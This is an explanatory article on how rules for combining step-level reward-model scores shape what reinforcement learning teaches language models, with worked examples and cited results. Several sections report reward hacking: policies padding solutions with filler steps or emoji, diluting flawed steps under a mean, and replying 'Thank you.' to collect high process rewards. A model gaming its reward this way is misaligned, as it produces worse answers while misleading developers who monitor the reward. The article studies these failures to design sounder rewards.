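# How the rule for combining local judgments shapes what a reward model teaches

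## How local judgments become one reward

A reward model scores another model's outputs. Developers of language models use the scores either to train a model to write higher-scoring outputs or to choose the best-scoring of several outputs. Both uses need a single number per output, but long outputs are rarely good or bad throughout. A twenty-step proof can fail at step fourteen, and a medical summary can be accurate except for one dangerous dose. Many systems therefore score an output in pieces and then combine the scores. The function that combines them is the aggregation rule, and it helps determine what kind of output the trained model produces.

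Much of the current practice goes back to work on mathematical reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared outcome supervision, which trains a reward model only on whether the final answer is right, with process supervision, which trains it on judgments of each step. For process supervision, the team collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. The resulting process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, picked out correct solutions more reliably than the outcome-trained model. To compare whole solutions, the team still had to combine the step scores into one, which they called "an important but straightforward detail." They multiplied the step probabilities together. Other systems combine step scores differently.

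### From output to reward

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole sequence. It trains a data-analysis agent, which answers questions about data files by writing and running code.

1. **Split.** The agent's run divides into segments, pieces that can be judged separately. Here a segment is one round of reasoning, code and result.
2. **Judge.** A second model, the judge, scores each segment. A sound step earns 1, a correctable slip such as a wrong file path earns 0.5, and a mistake with no way back earns 0.
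3. **Combine.** An aggregation rule turns these local judgments into one number. Qiu and colleagues took the mean of the step scores and averaged it with a score for the final answer.
4. **Update.** A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that runs with a high combined reward become more likely. The model in training is the policy.

We cover only the third stage here, but it depends on the second. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the judge as a function that takes a chain of *k* steps and returns *k* numbers between 0 and 1, which doesn't specify how to combine those numbers into one. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats an outcome reward model, which scores the whole output, as a process reward model with a single segment. The same scheme applies to fact-checking, where the segments are separate factual claims, and to checklists, where a grader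 goes through a list of requirements.

In the data-analysis example, the rule is applied after the judge has been trained, but a rule can also be used during training. Step labels are expensive, while labels for whole outputs are often nearly free because a program can check a final answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a step scorer from whole-output labels alone. At each step, their model estimated the probability that the solution so far contained an error. A rule merged these estimates into one probability that the whole solution was wrong, and training moved that probability towards the known label. The rule determines which steps' estimates are corrected. A plain average spreads the correction evenly over all steps, while a maximum applies it only to the step with the highest estimated probability of error. They then used the trained scorer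 in the usual way, to rank finished solutions. A developer can use one rule for training and a different one for ranking.

### The basic rules

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of an output's *n* segments, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Two made-up answers show how much the rules' results can differ. Answer A has ten segments, all scored 0.8. Answer B has nine segments scored 0.9 and one harmful segment scored 0.0.

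| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + … + sₙ | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | 0.11 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, α = 1 | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, with wᵢ = e^(−sᵢ/α) / (e^(−s₁/α) + … + e^(−sₙ/α)) | 0.80 | 0.71 |

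B ranks first under the sum, the mean and the maximum, and A under the other four. The mean favors B because nine segments that are each 0.1 better outweigh one that is 0.8 worse. Whether ranking B first is a mistake depends on what the zero stands for. B may well be the better answer if the zero marks a clumsy paragraph, but hardly anyone would want B if it marks a lethal dose, even though the ten numbers are the same in both cases.

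The sum and the mean rank outputs the same way when the outputs have equal numbers of segments. When the numbers differ, the two rules can rank outputs differently, and each is vulnerable in its own way to padding (adding easy, high-scoring material) or to dilution (one bad segment matters less as the output grows).

When the scores are probabilities, the product can be read as the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues used it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, recommends the product for judges that return only 0 or 1, where it is 1 only if every step passes. The product and the minimum are the same rule for such scores, but they differ a good deal when scores are graded. In answer A, the minimum is 0.8, but the product of ten scores of 0.8 is only 0.11. The geometric mean removes this effect of length by taking the *n*th root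 of the product.

Jia and colleagues defined the softmax-weighted mean for error probabilities, giving more weight to the steps most likely to be wrong. The table reverses the weighting for quality scores, so lower scores get more weight. The temperature α controls how unequal the weights are. As α approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst segment and the rule approaches the minimum; as α grows, it approaches the mean. At α = 1, the harmful segment in B carries about 21% of the weight and each of the others about 9%, which is enough to put A ahead. A stays ahead until α reaches about 7.6.

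Zeng and colleagues list another option, using only the last step's score. Adding up rewards can have the same effect. The textbook describes a method that rewards each step for the change in the judge's confidence. If confidence starts at zero and runs 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, the rewards are +0.4, +0.5 and −0.8, which add up to 0.1, the last score. To tell what a rule does, one therefore needs to know what quantity it combines as well as its name.

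### From the minimum to the maximum

Several of these rules belong to one family, the power mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* sets how much low scores count. The formula gives the ordinary mean at *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. It approaches the minimum as *p* goes to negative infinity and the maximum as *p* goes to positive infinity. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) proves that the power mean never falls as *p* rises, though it applies power means to ratios comparing each token's probability before and after a change in the policy, rather than to segment scores. A designer can therefore adjust strictness continuously by changing *p* instead of choosing between a few named rules.

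Answer A scores 0.8 at every value of *p* because its segments all have the same score. Answer B scores 0.85 at *p* = 2, 0.81 at *p* = 1 and 0.73 at *p* = 0.5. When *p* is zero or negative, B's single zero makes its whole score 0. The order of the two answers flips at about *p* = 0.89, so a rule only slightly stricter than the mean ranks A first. This threshold depends on the number of segments, which is ten here. If B had ninety-nine segments at 0.9 and one at zero, *p* would have to drop below about 0.09 before A ranked first.

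A rule for combining scores can be compensatory, conjunctive or disjunctive. Under a compensatory rule, such as the sum or the mean, a high score in one place can make up for a low score in another. Under a conjunctive rule, every part must be good enough. The standard example is the minimum, which fits the principle Jia and colleagues start from, that a chain of reasoning is correct only if each step is. Under a disjunctive rule, such as the maximum, one good part is enough. This suits a search agent that tries five sources and finds the answer in the last.

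The same rule can appear as a minimum or a maximum, depending on whether the scores measure quality or harm. "The solution is right if every step is right" and "the solution is wrong if any step is wrong" are the same statement, but the first is an "and" over quality and the second an "or" over errors. Papers that measure harm therefore take the maximum score where papers that measure quality take the minimum.

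If any segment scores zero, the product is zero, as under a conjunctive rule. When every score is above zero, strong segments can offset weak ones. For example, 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.36. The product therefore does not fit neatly under any of the three terms.

### Selecting and training on the combined score

The simplest use of a combined score is best-of-N. The model writes N outputs for the same prompt, the rule scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Only the ranking matters, so B's lead of 0.01 under the mean is enough to select it, just as A's lead of 0.8 is under the minimum.

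Lightman and colleagues used best-of-N with up to 1,860 solutions per problem and found that the rule made little difference. Choosing by the product gave a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum gave one on 77.6%. When they counted steps with ambiguous labels as wrong instead of right, the minimum did slightly better, at 77.8% to the product's 77.4%. This is decent evidence that the two strict rules are interchangeable for picking among solutions to mathematics problems. It is weaker evidence about training, because the model that wrote the solutions had never been trained to raise the score.

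Choosing from more candidates can lower accuracy when the reward model judges poorly, even if its scores aren't used for training. Qiu and colleagues tried a large reward model built for mathematics on data-analysis tasks, and accuracy fell from 31.3% to 29.1% when they doubled the number of candidates from 8 to 16. More candidates also mean more chances for a wrong one to receive a high score.

For training, many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output receives its combined reward R. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

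advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that any single-number reward works. Every rule in the table can therefore supply R.

Because the formula subtracts the group mean, adding the same amount (say, 0.1) to every output's reward has no effect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so one output can gain only relative to the others. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

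Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain this with eight attempts at one mathematics problem. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the group contributes nothing to training, because the policy learns from the difference between successes and failures. With right-or-wrong rewards, the training signal is strongest when the attempts split evenly. On a set of about 216,000 problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

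In a group containing only A and B, aggregating by the mean gives A a reward of 0.80 and B a reward of 0.81. The group mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. Aggregating by the minimum gives rewards of 0.8 and 0, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a lead of 0.01 produce the same advantages as a lead of 0.8. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, would give advantages of ±0.005 in the first case and ±0.4 in the second.

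The combining rule also affects which outputs tie. Suppose every output in a group has at least one segment scored zero, but some have one and others have six. The minimum and the product give all of them a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The mean still separates them. A strict rule can therefore leave the policy with no training signal on the prompts where it performs worst.

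Mishra and colleagues stress that standard GRPO also applies an output's advantage to all of its tokens. Training therefore makes all ten of B's segments, the nine good ones and the harmful one, more likely when B wins under the mean and less likely when it loses under the minimum. Some methods avoid this by giving each step its own advantage. One version in the textbook still uses a sum, because it standardises the step scores within the group and credits each step with the total from that step to the end of the output.

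### Segments and criteria

A local judgment can score either a segment or a criterion, and the two are easy to confuse. A segment is a part of the output, such as a paragraph, a reasoning step, a factual claim or an agent's action. A criterion is a rubric item that the judge applies to the whole output, such as "states the correct diagnosis" or "explains the side effects". The formulas above work for both, but the two behave differently in training. The designer fixes the number of criteria in advance, whereas the policy can change the number of segments by writing more or less. An output can also fail a criterion without any one segment being at fault. If an answer never mentions the side effects, for example, a judge who looks only at segments may still give every one of them full marks.

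A weakness of checklist scores is that they usually don't show which part of an output they apply to. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that existing methods combine all rubric items into one number per output, so training punishes correct steps in failed attempts and rewards incorrect steps in successful ones. The paper instead assigns each rubric item to the reasoning step it concerns.

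A system can also divide its judgments by both segment and criterion. In *FaithMed* (2026), which trains a model to reason from medical evidence, the judge checks each search or answer step against the criteria relevant to it and returns a yes or no for each criterion. One rule combines these verdicts into a score for the step, and the training algorithm compares that score with those of other steps taken in similar situations. A system that also combines step scores into a total needs a second rule, which can be stricter or more lenient than the first.

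## Sums and averages: how good segments offset a bad one

Answer B has nine segments at 0.9 and one harmful segment at 0. It scores higher than answer A under both the sum and the mean because both rules are compensatory, meaning that high scores on some segments can offset a low score on another. The two rules differ in how much the harmful segment lowers B's score and in how a policy can make up the loss.

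### What the mean pays for

Suppose an output has *n* segments, all scoring *g* except one bad segment that scores *b*. Its mean is

mean = g − (g − b) / n

The bad segment lowers the average by its shortfall, g − b, divided by the number of segments. In B, the shortfall is 0.9 and the average falls by 0.09. In an answer with a hundred segments, the same shortfall would lower the average by 0.009. This dilution happens in any long output, whether or not a policy has learned to exploit it.

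A policy can also bring dilution about by writing more. If the current mean is *m* and the policy adds a segment that scores *s*, the mean changes by

(s − m) / (n + 1)

Adding a segment therefore raises the reward whenever the segment scores above the current mean. Ten more segments at 0.9 lift B from 0.81 to 0.855 without changing the harmful segment. Rewriting the harmful segment to score 0.9 would lift B to 0.90, so the padding raises the reward by half as much as the repair would. In general, *k* extra segments at *g* recover k / (n + k) of the lost reward, so ninety extra segments would recover nine tenths of B's loss. Padding is easiest for the worst outputs, because their mean is low and almost any competent filler scores above it.

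The mean rises when the policy deletes any segment that scores below it. This is useful if the segment is harmful, but it also rewards the policy for deleting a difficult but necessary step that the judge rates at 0.7 when the mean is higher. In the extreme case, a response with a single segment at 0.9 earns as much as one with nine segments at 0.9.

### What the sum pays for

In a sum, a shortfall of 0.9 in one segment lowers the total by 0.9, whether the output has ten segments or a thousand. But every segment with a positive score raises the total, even a poor one, so the policy can always make up the loss by writing more segments. Adding ten segments at 0.9 raises B's total from 8.1 to 17.1, while repairing the harmful segment adds only 0.9.

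This incentive depends on where zero lies on the judge's scale. If a designer subtracts 1 from every score, so that scores run from −1 to 0, the judge's opinions and the ranking under the mean stay the same. Under the sum, however, every imperfect segment now lowers the total, so a policy does best by stopping early. GRPO cancels a constant added to every *output's* reward, but not one added to every *segment's* score, because the total then shifts by the constant times the number of segments.

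| Version of answer B | Segments | Mean | Sum | Sum with 1 subtracted from each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.81 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Harmful segment repaired to 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Harmful segment deleted | 9 | 0.90 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Ten more segments at 0.9 | 20 | 0.855 | 17.1 | −2.9 |
| Ten more segments at 0.2 | 20 | 0.505 | 10.1 | −9.9 |
| Only one good segment kept | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

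When scores are positive, the sum gives no reason to delete the harmful segment, and adding ten poor segments that score 0.2 each raises the total more than twice as much as repairing it. When scores are negative, the sum is highest for the version that says almost nothing. The mean avoids both extremes, but it gives the repaired answer the same score as the single leftover segment.

### Repeated steps under a summed reward

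Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran into the length incentive when they trained a small language model on mathematics problems with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. The model received 5 for a correct final answer, plus the sum of its step scores from a process reward model. Each step could score up to 1, so six filler steps at 0.9 added 5.4, more than the reward for a correct answer.

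The policy learned to write filler. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and later steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The reward model rated some of the last steps, including "Step nothing", at only 0.12 to 0.20, but even these low scores added to the response's total, which reached 146.42.

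The earlier filler probably scored high because of how the team labeled its training data. They counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. An empty step rarely stops later steps from reaching that answer, so it passes this test. A stricter judge would therefore have helped, but with summed scores it would have had to give useless steps zero or less.

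Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step score *s* and caps the result at zero:

reward = min(s − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.8, Clip gives a step scored 0.98 a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.12 a reward of −0.68. Filler can no longer raise the total, and poor filler lowers it. Because no step reward is positive, Clip on its own would favor short solutions, so the incentive to keep working has to come from the reward for a correct answer.

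The second remedy, Delta, is a form of differencing. Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no reward from the process reward model, and the one before it keeps its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. For every step except the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its own score, so appending more steps doesn't increase the total. The textbook method in the previous section subtracts the preceding score instead, which makes the total equal the last score.

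The team tested each version on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + standardized step scores, after 2 passes | 29.7% |
| Correct answer + standardized step scores, after 5 passes | 12.4% |
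| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Standardizing the step scores only delayed the collapse, while Clip and Delta prevented it. Even with both remedies, the step scores added little. Across six models, results ranged from 0.4 points below to 0.9 points above training on correct answers alone. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar collapse under summed rewards, where the model wrote thinking steps but never solved the problem.

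Both remedies have stayed in use. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists them among the ways to stop a model from earning reward through repetition or excessive length. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses an idea similar to Clip for agents. A model judge rewards good working habits, such as repeated attempts to fix and retry, but an agent could fake these by running the same test command several times. To counter this, the system also uses automatic checks that score each tool call −1 if it fits a known pattern of this kind and 0 otherwise, so an agent can't accumulate reward from these scores.

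*Learning to Present* (2026) uses differencing to train an agent that makes slides. The reward for each action is the resulting change in the presentation's quality score, plus a separate term for the action itself. The quality changes add up to the final quality minus the starting quality, however many actions the agent takes. The action terms don't cancel this way, so if they were positive on average, extra actions would still increase the total reward.

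Differencing also makes the training signal sparser. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step for the change in the model's estimated chance of reaching the right answer. A solution usually needs several steps before its chances improve, so the estimate often stays the same for many steps, which leaves most rewards at zero. To address this, the method looks a limited number of steps ahead for the next real change and credits the current step with a discounted part of it.

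### Padding and shrinking under an average

Dividing the sum by the number of steps, a seemingly simpler remedy, can reward padding. Gao and colleagues tested it by hand-editing solutions to repeat the closing sentence ("The answer is: 110"). With enough repeats, the padded solution had a higher average reward than the original. They didn't train a policy on this reward, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit this weakness.

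In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to solve mathematics problems. The reward gave 60% of the weight to a judge's verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps the judge marked correct, which is an average of ones and zeros. Reward and step count rose together throughout training. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early on, but later took 39 steps on the same problem, after it had begun to split simple additions into several intermediate calculations. The team compared four ways of using the judge's output, and this one gave the lowest test accuracy.

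The gain from such padding is small. Lengthening a solution with one wrong step from 19 steps to 39 raises the weighted step term from 0.379 to 0.390. But when all sixteen solutions to a problem receive the same overall verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO magnifies that difference.

Averaging may not be the only reason step counts grew. They also grew under another of the team's rewards, which had no averaged term. Under that reward, the judge missed most errors in long solutions, so length increased the reward by making mistakes harder to catch. The same weakness could have contributed to the growth under the average.

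In the same study, a reward that also divided by step count had the opposite result, and the policy packed each solution into a single step. Each correct step in a solution of *K* steps earned 1/K. The algorithm then subtracted the average step reward μ, taken over all steps in the group, and added up the results. For a fully correct solution, the total from the first step onward is proportional to

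K × (1/K − μ) = 1 − Kμ

If μ is 0.1, a one-step solution gets 0.9 and a ten-step solution gets 0. Subtracting a constant from each step's score before summing penalizes each step, just as moving the zero point does in the table for answer B.

### The mean against the minimum in medical questions

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared the mean with a stricter rule. Their method, PROSE, trains a model on the same unlabeled multiple-choice medical questions it is tested on. Earlier work on training without labels rewarded each sampled answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's samples. With only four or five options, different faulty arguments often lead to the same wrong letter, which training then reinforces. The team confirmed this on mathematics problems by changing only the answer format. Majority-vote training improved accuracy on open-ended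 questions but eventually collapsed on four-option versions of them.

In PROSE, a medical process reward model estimates the probability that each reasoning step is correct, and the lowest estimate becomes the reward. A response without a readable final answer gets zero. GRPO then updates the policy using 32 sampled responses per question. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, average accuracy over four medical datasets rose from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% for majority-vote training.

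To isolate the effect of the combining rule, the team replaced the minimum with the mean on one dataset, the five-option version of MedQA, and kept everything else the same. With the minimum, accuracy rose 8.5 points above that of the untrained model. With the mean, it ended 0.9 points below. The mean reward climbed to nearly 1.0, its maximum, while accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, and a developer watching only the reward would have mistaken it for success. The minimum reward leveled off at about 0.73 to 0.75, but the two reward levels aren't directly comparable because the minimum of a set of scores can't exceed their mean.

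Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution, in which the policy surrounds flawed steps with high-scoring ones. This is plausible, but they don't report step counts or response lengths that would confirm it. Dilution alone would require many steps. If one step scores 0 and the rest score 1, a mean of 0.98 takes fifty steps, which leaves about 40 tokens per step under the study's limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The policy may also have dropped difficult steps or found phrasings that the reward model overrates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy can exploit a mean, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

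The gains under the minimum look like real improvements in reasoning, since a policy trained only on five-option MedQA also did better on three datasets it had not trained on, by 1.1 to 9.4 points. But PROSE needs a process reward model for the subject and a policy capable enough to learn from it. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, PROSE reached 73.4% on average, against 68.5% for best-of-N selection with the same reward model. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, selection did better, at 63.3% against 61.4%.

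### Why agent rewards often use an average

An agent can almost always take another action, so a summed reward is especially risky. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, designed a reward for agents that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and clicking. It combines a score for the whole run with the mean of the step scores:

reward = run score + 2 × mean step score

The judge sorts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. Completing a sub-goal scores 0.15, choosing correctly between confusable options scores 0.10, and an ordinary step scores 0. A pointless repeat scores −0.05 and a harmful wrong action scores −0.15. The designers averaged these scores so that an agent couldn't raise its total reward just by taking more steps.

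The averaged step term always lies between −0.3 and +0.3, so it can adjust the run score, which ranges from 0 to 1, without outweighing it. If the step scores were summed instead, with the same weight, ten correct choices would add 2.0, and an agent could score higher by collecting easy choices than by finishing the task.

Averaging dilutes the penalty for a mistake as a run gets longer. One wrong action among otherwise ordinary steps gives a step term of −0.06 in a five-step run and −0.02 in a fifteen-step run, the longest allowed in training. An agent that has made a mistake in a five-step run can therefore gain 0.04 by adding ten ordinary steps. If the judge recognizes the extra steps as pointless repeats, the step term instead falls from −0.06 to about −0.09. Protection against padding therefore depends on the judge's classes as well as on the averaging rule.

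Wan and colleagues explain their choice of an average over a sum, but they never tried a sum. They did test the averaged step term, which raised success on held-out tasks in a presentation program from 33.6% to 38.8%. That gain is encouraging but not conclusive, because the standard deviation across repeated runs was about 2 points, and a simple pass-or-fail reward from the same judge had already reached 35.9%.

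They also checked for reward hacking, using a second model and three applications. Over training, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points according to the judge and 9.5 points according to a separate rule-based check. Most of the improvement was therefore real, unlike under the mean in PROSE. One likely reason is that the step average only supplemented a judgment of the whole run, whereas in PROSE the mean was the entire reward for any response with a readable answer.

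### When compensation is right

A compensatory rule suits an output whose good and bad parts offset each other for the person using it. In a list of thirty restaurant tips, a dull tip wastes one entry but leaves the other twenty-nine as useful as before, so the quality of the list is additive. A sum fits if each additional tip is worth having, while a mean fits if the length is fixed or if readers will look at only a few entries, because the mean is the expected quality of a random entry.

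When the policy decides how many parts there are, as with factual claims, it can pad with easy true statements. Fixing the number in advance removes the incentive to pad, but parts can still offset each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the usual weighted checklist, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

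Compensation also works well when errors are minor and independent, so that one error doesn't spoil the segments around it. For example, a data-analysis agent might mistype a file path, then notice and correct it. But when step fourteen of a proof is wrong, everything that relies on it fails too, so the score of that one step understates the damage.

To handle a serious but isolated harm, a designer might keep the mean and widen the scale. If the lethal dose in answer B scored −10 instead of 0, B's mean would fall from 0.81 to −0.19, far below A's 0.80. But the lethal segment, now 10.9 points below the others, still lowers the mean less as the answer grows. B would again score higher than A if it had more than 109 segments, all at 0.9 except the lethal one. A larger penalty therefore increases the padding needed to offset the harm, but padding can still offset it.

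Adding up the good parts also suits tasks with several sub-questions, where an agent should get credit for each one it solves, even if it fails at others. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using agents on such tasks with three different rewards and otherwise identical settings. When the reward was the share of required sub-tasks solved, the number of turns exploded and training collapsed. The reward could never exceed 1 and the list of sub-tasks was fixed, but extra tool calls carried no penalty and might always help. When the reward was the number of sub-tasks solved per tool call, the agents became overcautious. The number of turns dropped sharply, and training later collapsed.

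Training was stable with the harmonic mean of the two measures. For an agent that solves *x* of *n* sub-tasks in *c* tool calls, this simplifies to

reward = 2x / (n + c)

Each solved sub-task still adds to the reward, but each call now lowers it. Another call raises the expected reward only if its chance of solving another sub-task exceeds half the current reward. An agent that has solved four of five sub-tasks in eight calls has a reward of 8/13, or about 0.62, so it should expect a higher reward from another call only if the chance of success is above about 31%.

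## Minimum, product and maximum: when one segment decides the reward

Under the minimum, padding can't offset answer B's harmful segment, because adding good segments doesn't raise the lowest score. One low score also strongly affects the product and the geometric mean, though both depend on the other scores too. Under the maximum, the reward instead depends only on the best segment.

### What each rule pays for

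One way to compare the rules is to ask how much the reward rises when a single segment improves slightly. Under the mean, every segment earns 1/n of its improvement. The other rules divide the credit less evenly:

- **Minimum:** the lowest-scoring segment earns its full improvement and the others earn nothing.
- **Product:** a segment earns its improvement times the product of all the other scores.
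- **Geometric mean:** segment *i* earns its improvement times G / (n × sᵢ), where G is the current geometric mean.
- **Maximum:** the highest-scoring segment earns its full improvement and the others earn nothing.

A score of exactly zero would wipe out the product and the geometric mean, so the table gives B's harmful segment 0.1 instead.

| Version of answer B | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Maximum |
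|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine segments at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Harmful segment half repaired, to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.194 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Harmful segment repaired to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful segment deleted | 0.90 | 0.387 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten more segments at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One good segment polished to 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
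| Only one good segment kept | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the minimum, padding the response or polishing its other segments doesn't raise the reward. Repairing the harmful segment gets full credit, but so does deleting it. An extra segment can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so this rule encourages the policy to write less.

The product makes this incentive much stronger, because every segment scored below 1 lowers the reward. Twenty steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, which is less than a single step scored 0.5. Among the segments that remain, improving the worst one raises the product most. In the first row, a small improvement to the harmful segment raises the reward nine times as much as the same improvement to a good one.

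The geometric mean keeps the nine-to-one ratio and removes the length effect, so twenty steps at 0.95 score 0.95. But padding can raise the reward again, because any new segment that scores above the current geometric mean increases it. Ten more good segments lift B from 0.72 to 0.81, nearly half the gain from a full repair. Zero is the only segment score that padding can't offset, and a judge that outputs probabilities may never give it.

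Under the maximum, only improving a good segment changes B's reward. Adding a segment can't lower the maximum and gives the policy another chance at a high score, so the policy does best by making many varied attempts. That suits a search agent, but in a medical answer, a lethal dose doesn't lower the reward as long as some other passage is excellent.

### PURE: from summed to minimum future reward

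*Stop Summation* tested the minimum in training. Its starting point was a mismatch in how developers used process reward models. To choose among finished solutions, they usually took the minimum or the product of the step scores, but standard reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Each step's return, the quantity that training tries to increase, is the step's own reward plus all later ones, discounted by a factor γ:

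return at step *t* = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

PURE, the paper's method, replaces the sum with a minimum. If *w* is the worst step, then

return at step *t* = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one share its low return because they led the model to it. Steps after it get nothing because they can't change the minimum.

The team implemented this without changing the training algorithm. They transformed each step reward and let the algorithm add up the results as usual:

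transformed rᵢ = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

These are the weights of the softmax-weighted mean, with T in place of α. As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward, and without discounting, the ordinary sum in that limit equals the minimum return. The main experiments used T = 0.1.

The paper works through a nine-step solution with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Its reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. The last row below applies the exact minimum to the same scores.

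| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Summed return | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| PURE, T = 1 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Exact minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

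Summation makes the three planning steps more likely and all six calculation steps less likely, even the two that scored well. A policy that learns from many such solutions will plan and never calculate. PURE makes every step less likely, as a reward for correct answers would. At T = 1, the largest reduction is at step 5, the first wrong step.

For the experiments, the team trained a process reward model on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues and used about 8,000 competition problems. One training version used only process rewards. Another used only verifiable rewards, which are 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A third used process rewards throughout and added verifiable rewards on a random tenth of the problems.

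With summed returns, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward included verified answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. With minimum returns, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and gave these averages:

| Base model | Untrained | Process rewards only | Verifiable rewards only | Process + 10% verifiable |
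|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Process rewards alone roughly matched verifiable rewards and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. Adding the verified tenth improved all three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, but nearly all of its gain comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% with the mixed reward and 45.4% with process rewards alone. The other two models still gained about 2.5 points when AMC23 is excluded.

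PURE is strong evidence against summing step scores, but it didn't test the mean. The evidence that the minimum is better than the mean comes from PROSE, where Fan and colleagues swapped one rule for the other.

### Reward hacking under the minimum

With process rewards alone, PURE still ended in reward hacking. At step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step from the question and the steps before it, so the score can't account for the missing solution, and these replies were rated highly. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because when a reply has only one inoffensive step, the minimum is that step's high score. This happened in every run that relied on process rewards alone. The accuracies in the table come from the best saved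 checkpoints, so they don't reflect the later collapse.

Verified answers helped because an empty reply can't be correct. In an earlier report on the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues kept training stable for 500 steps with the same one-tenth mix.

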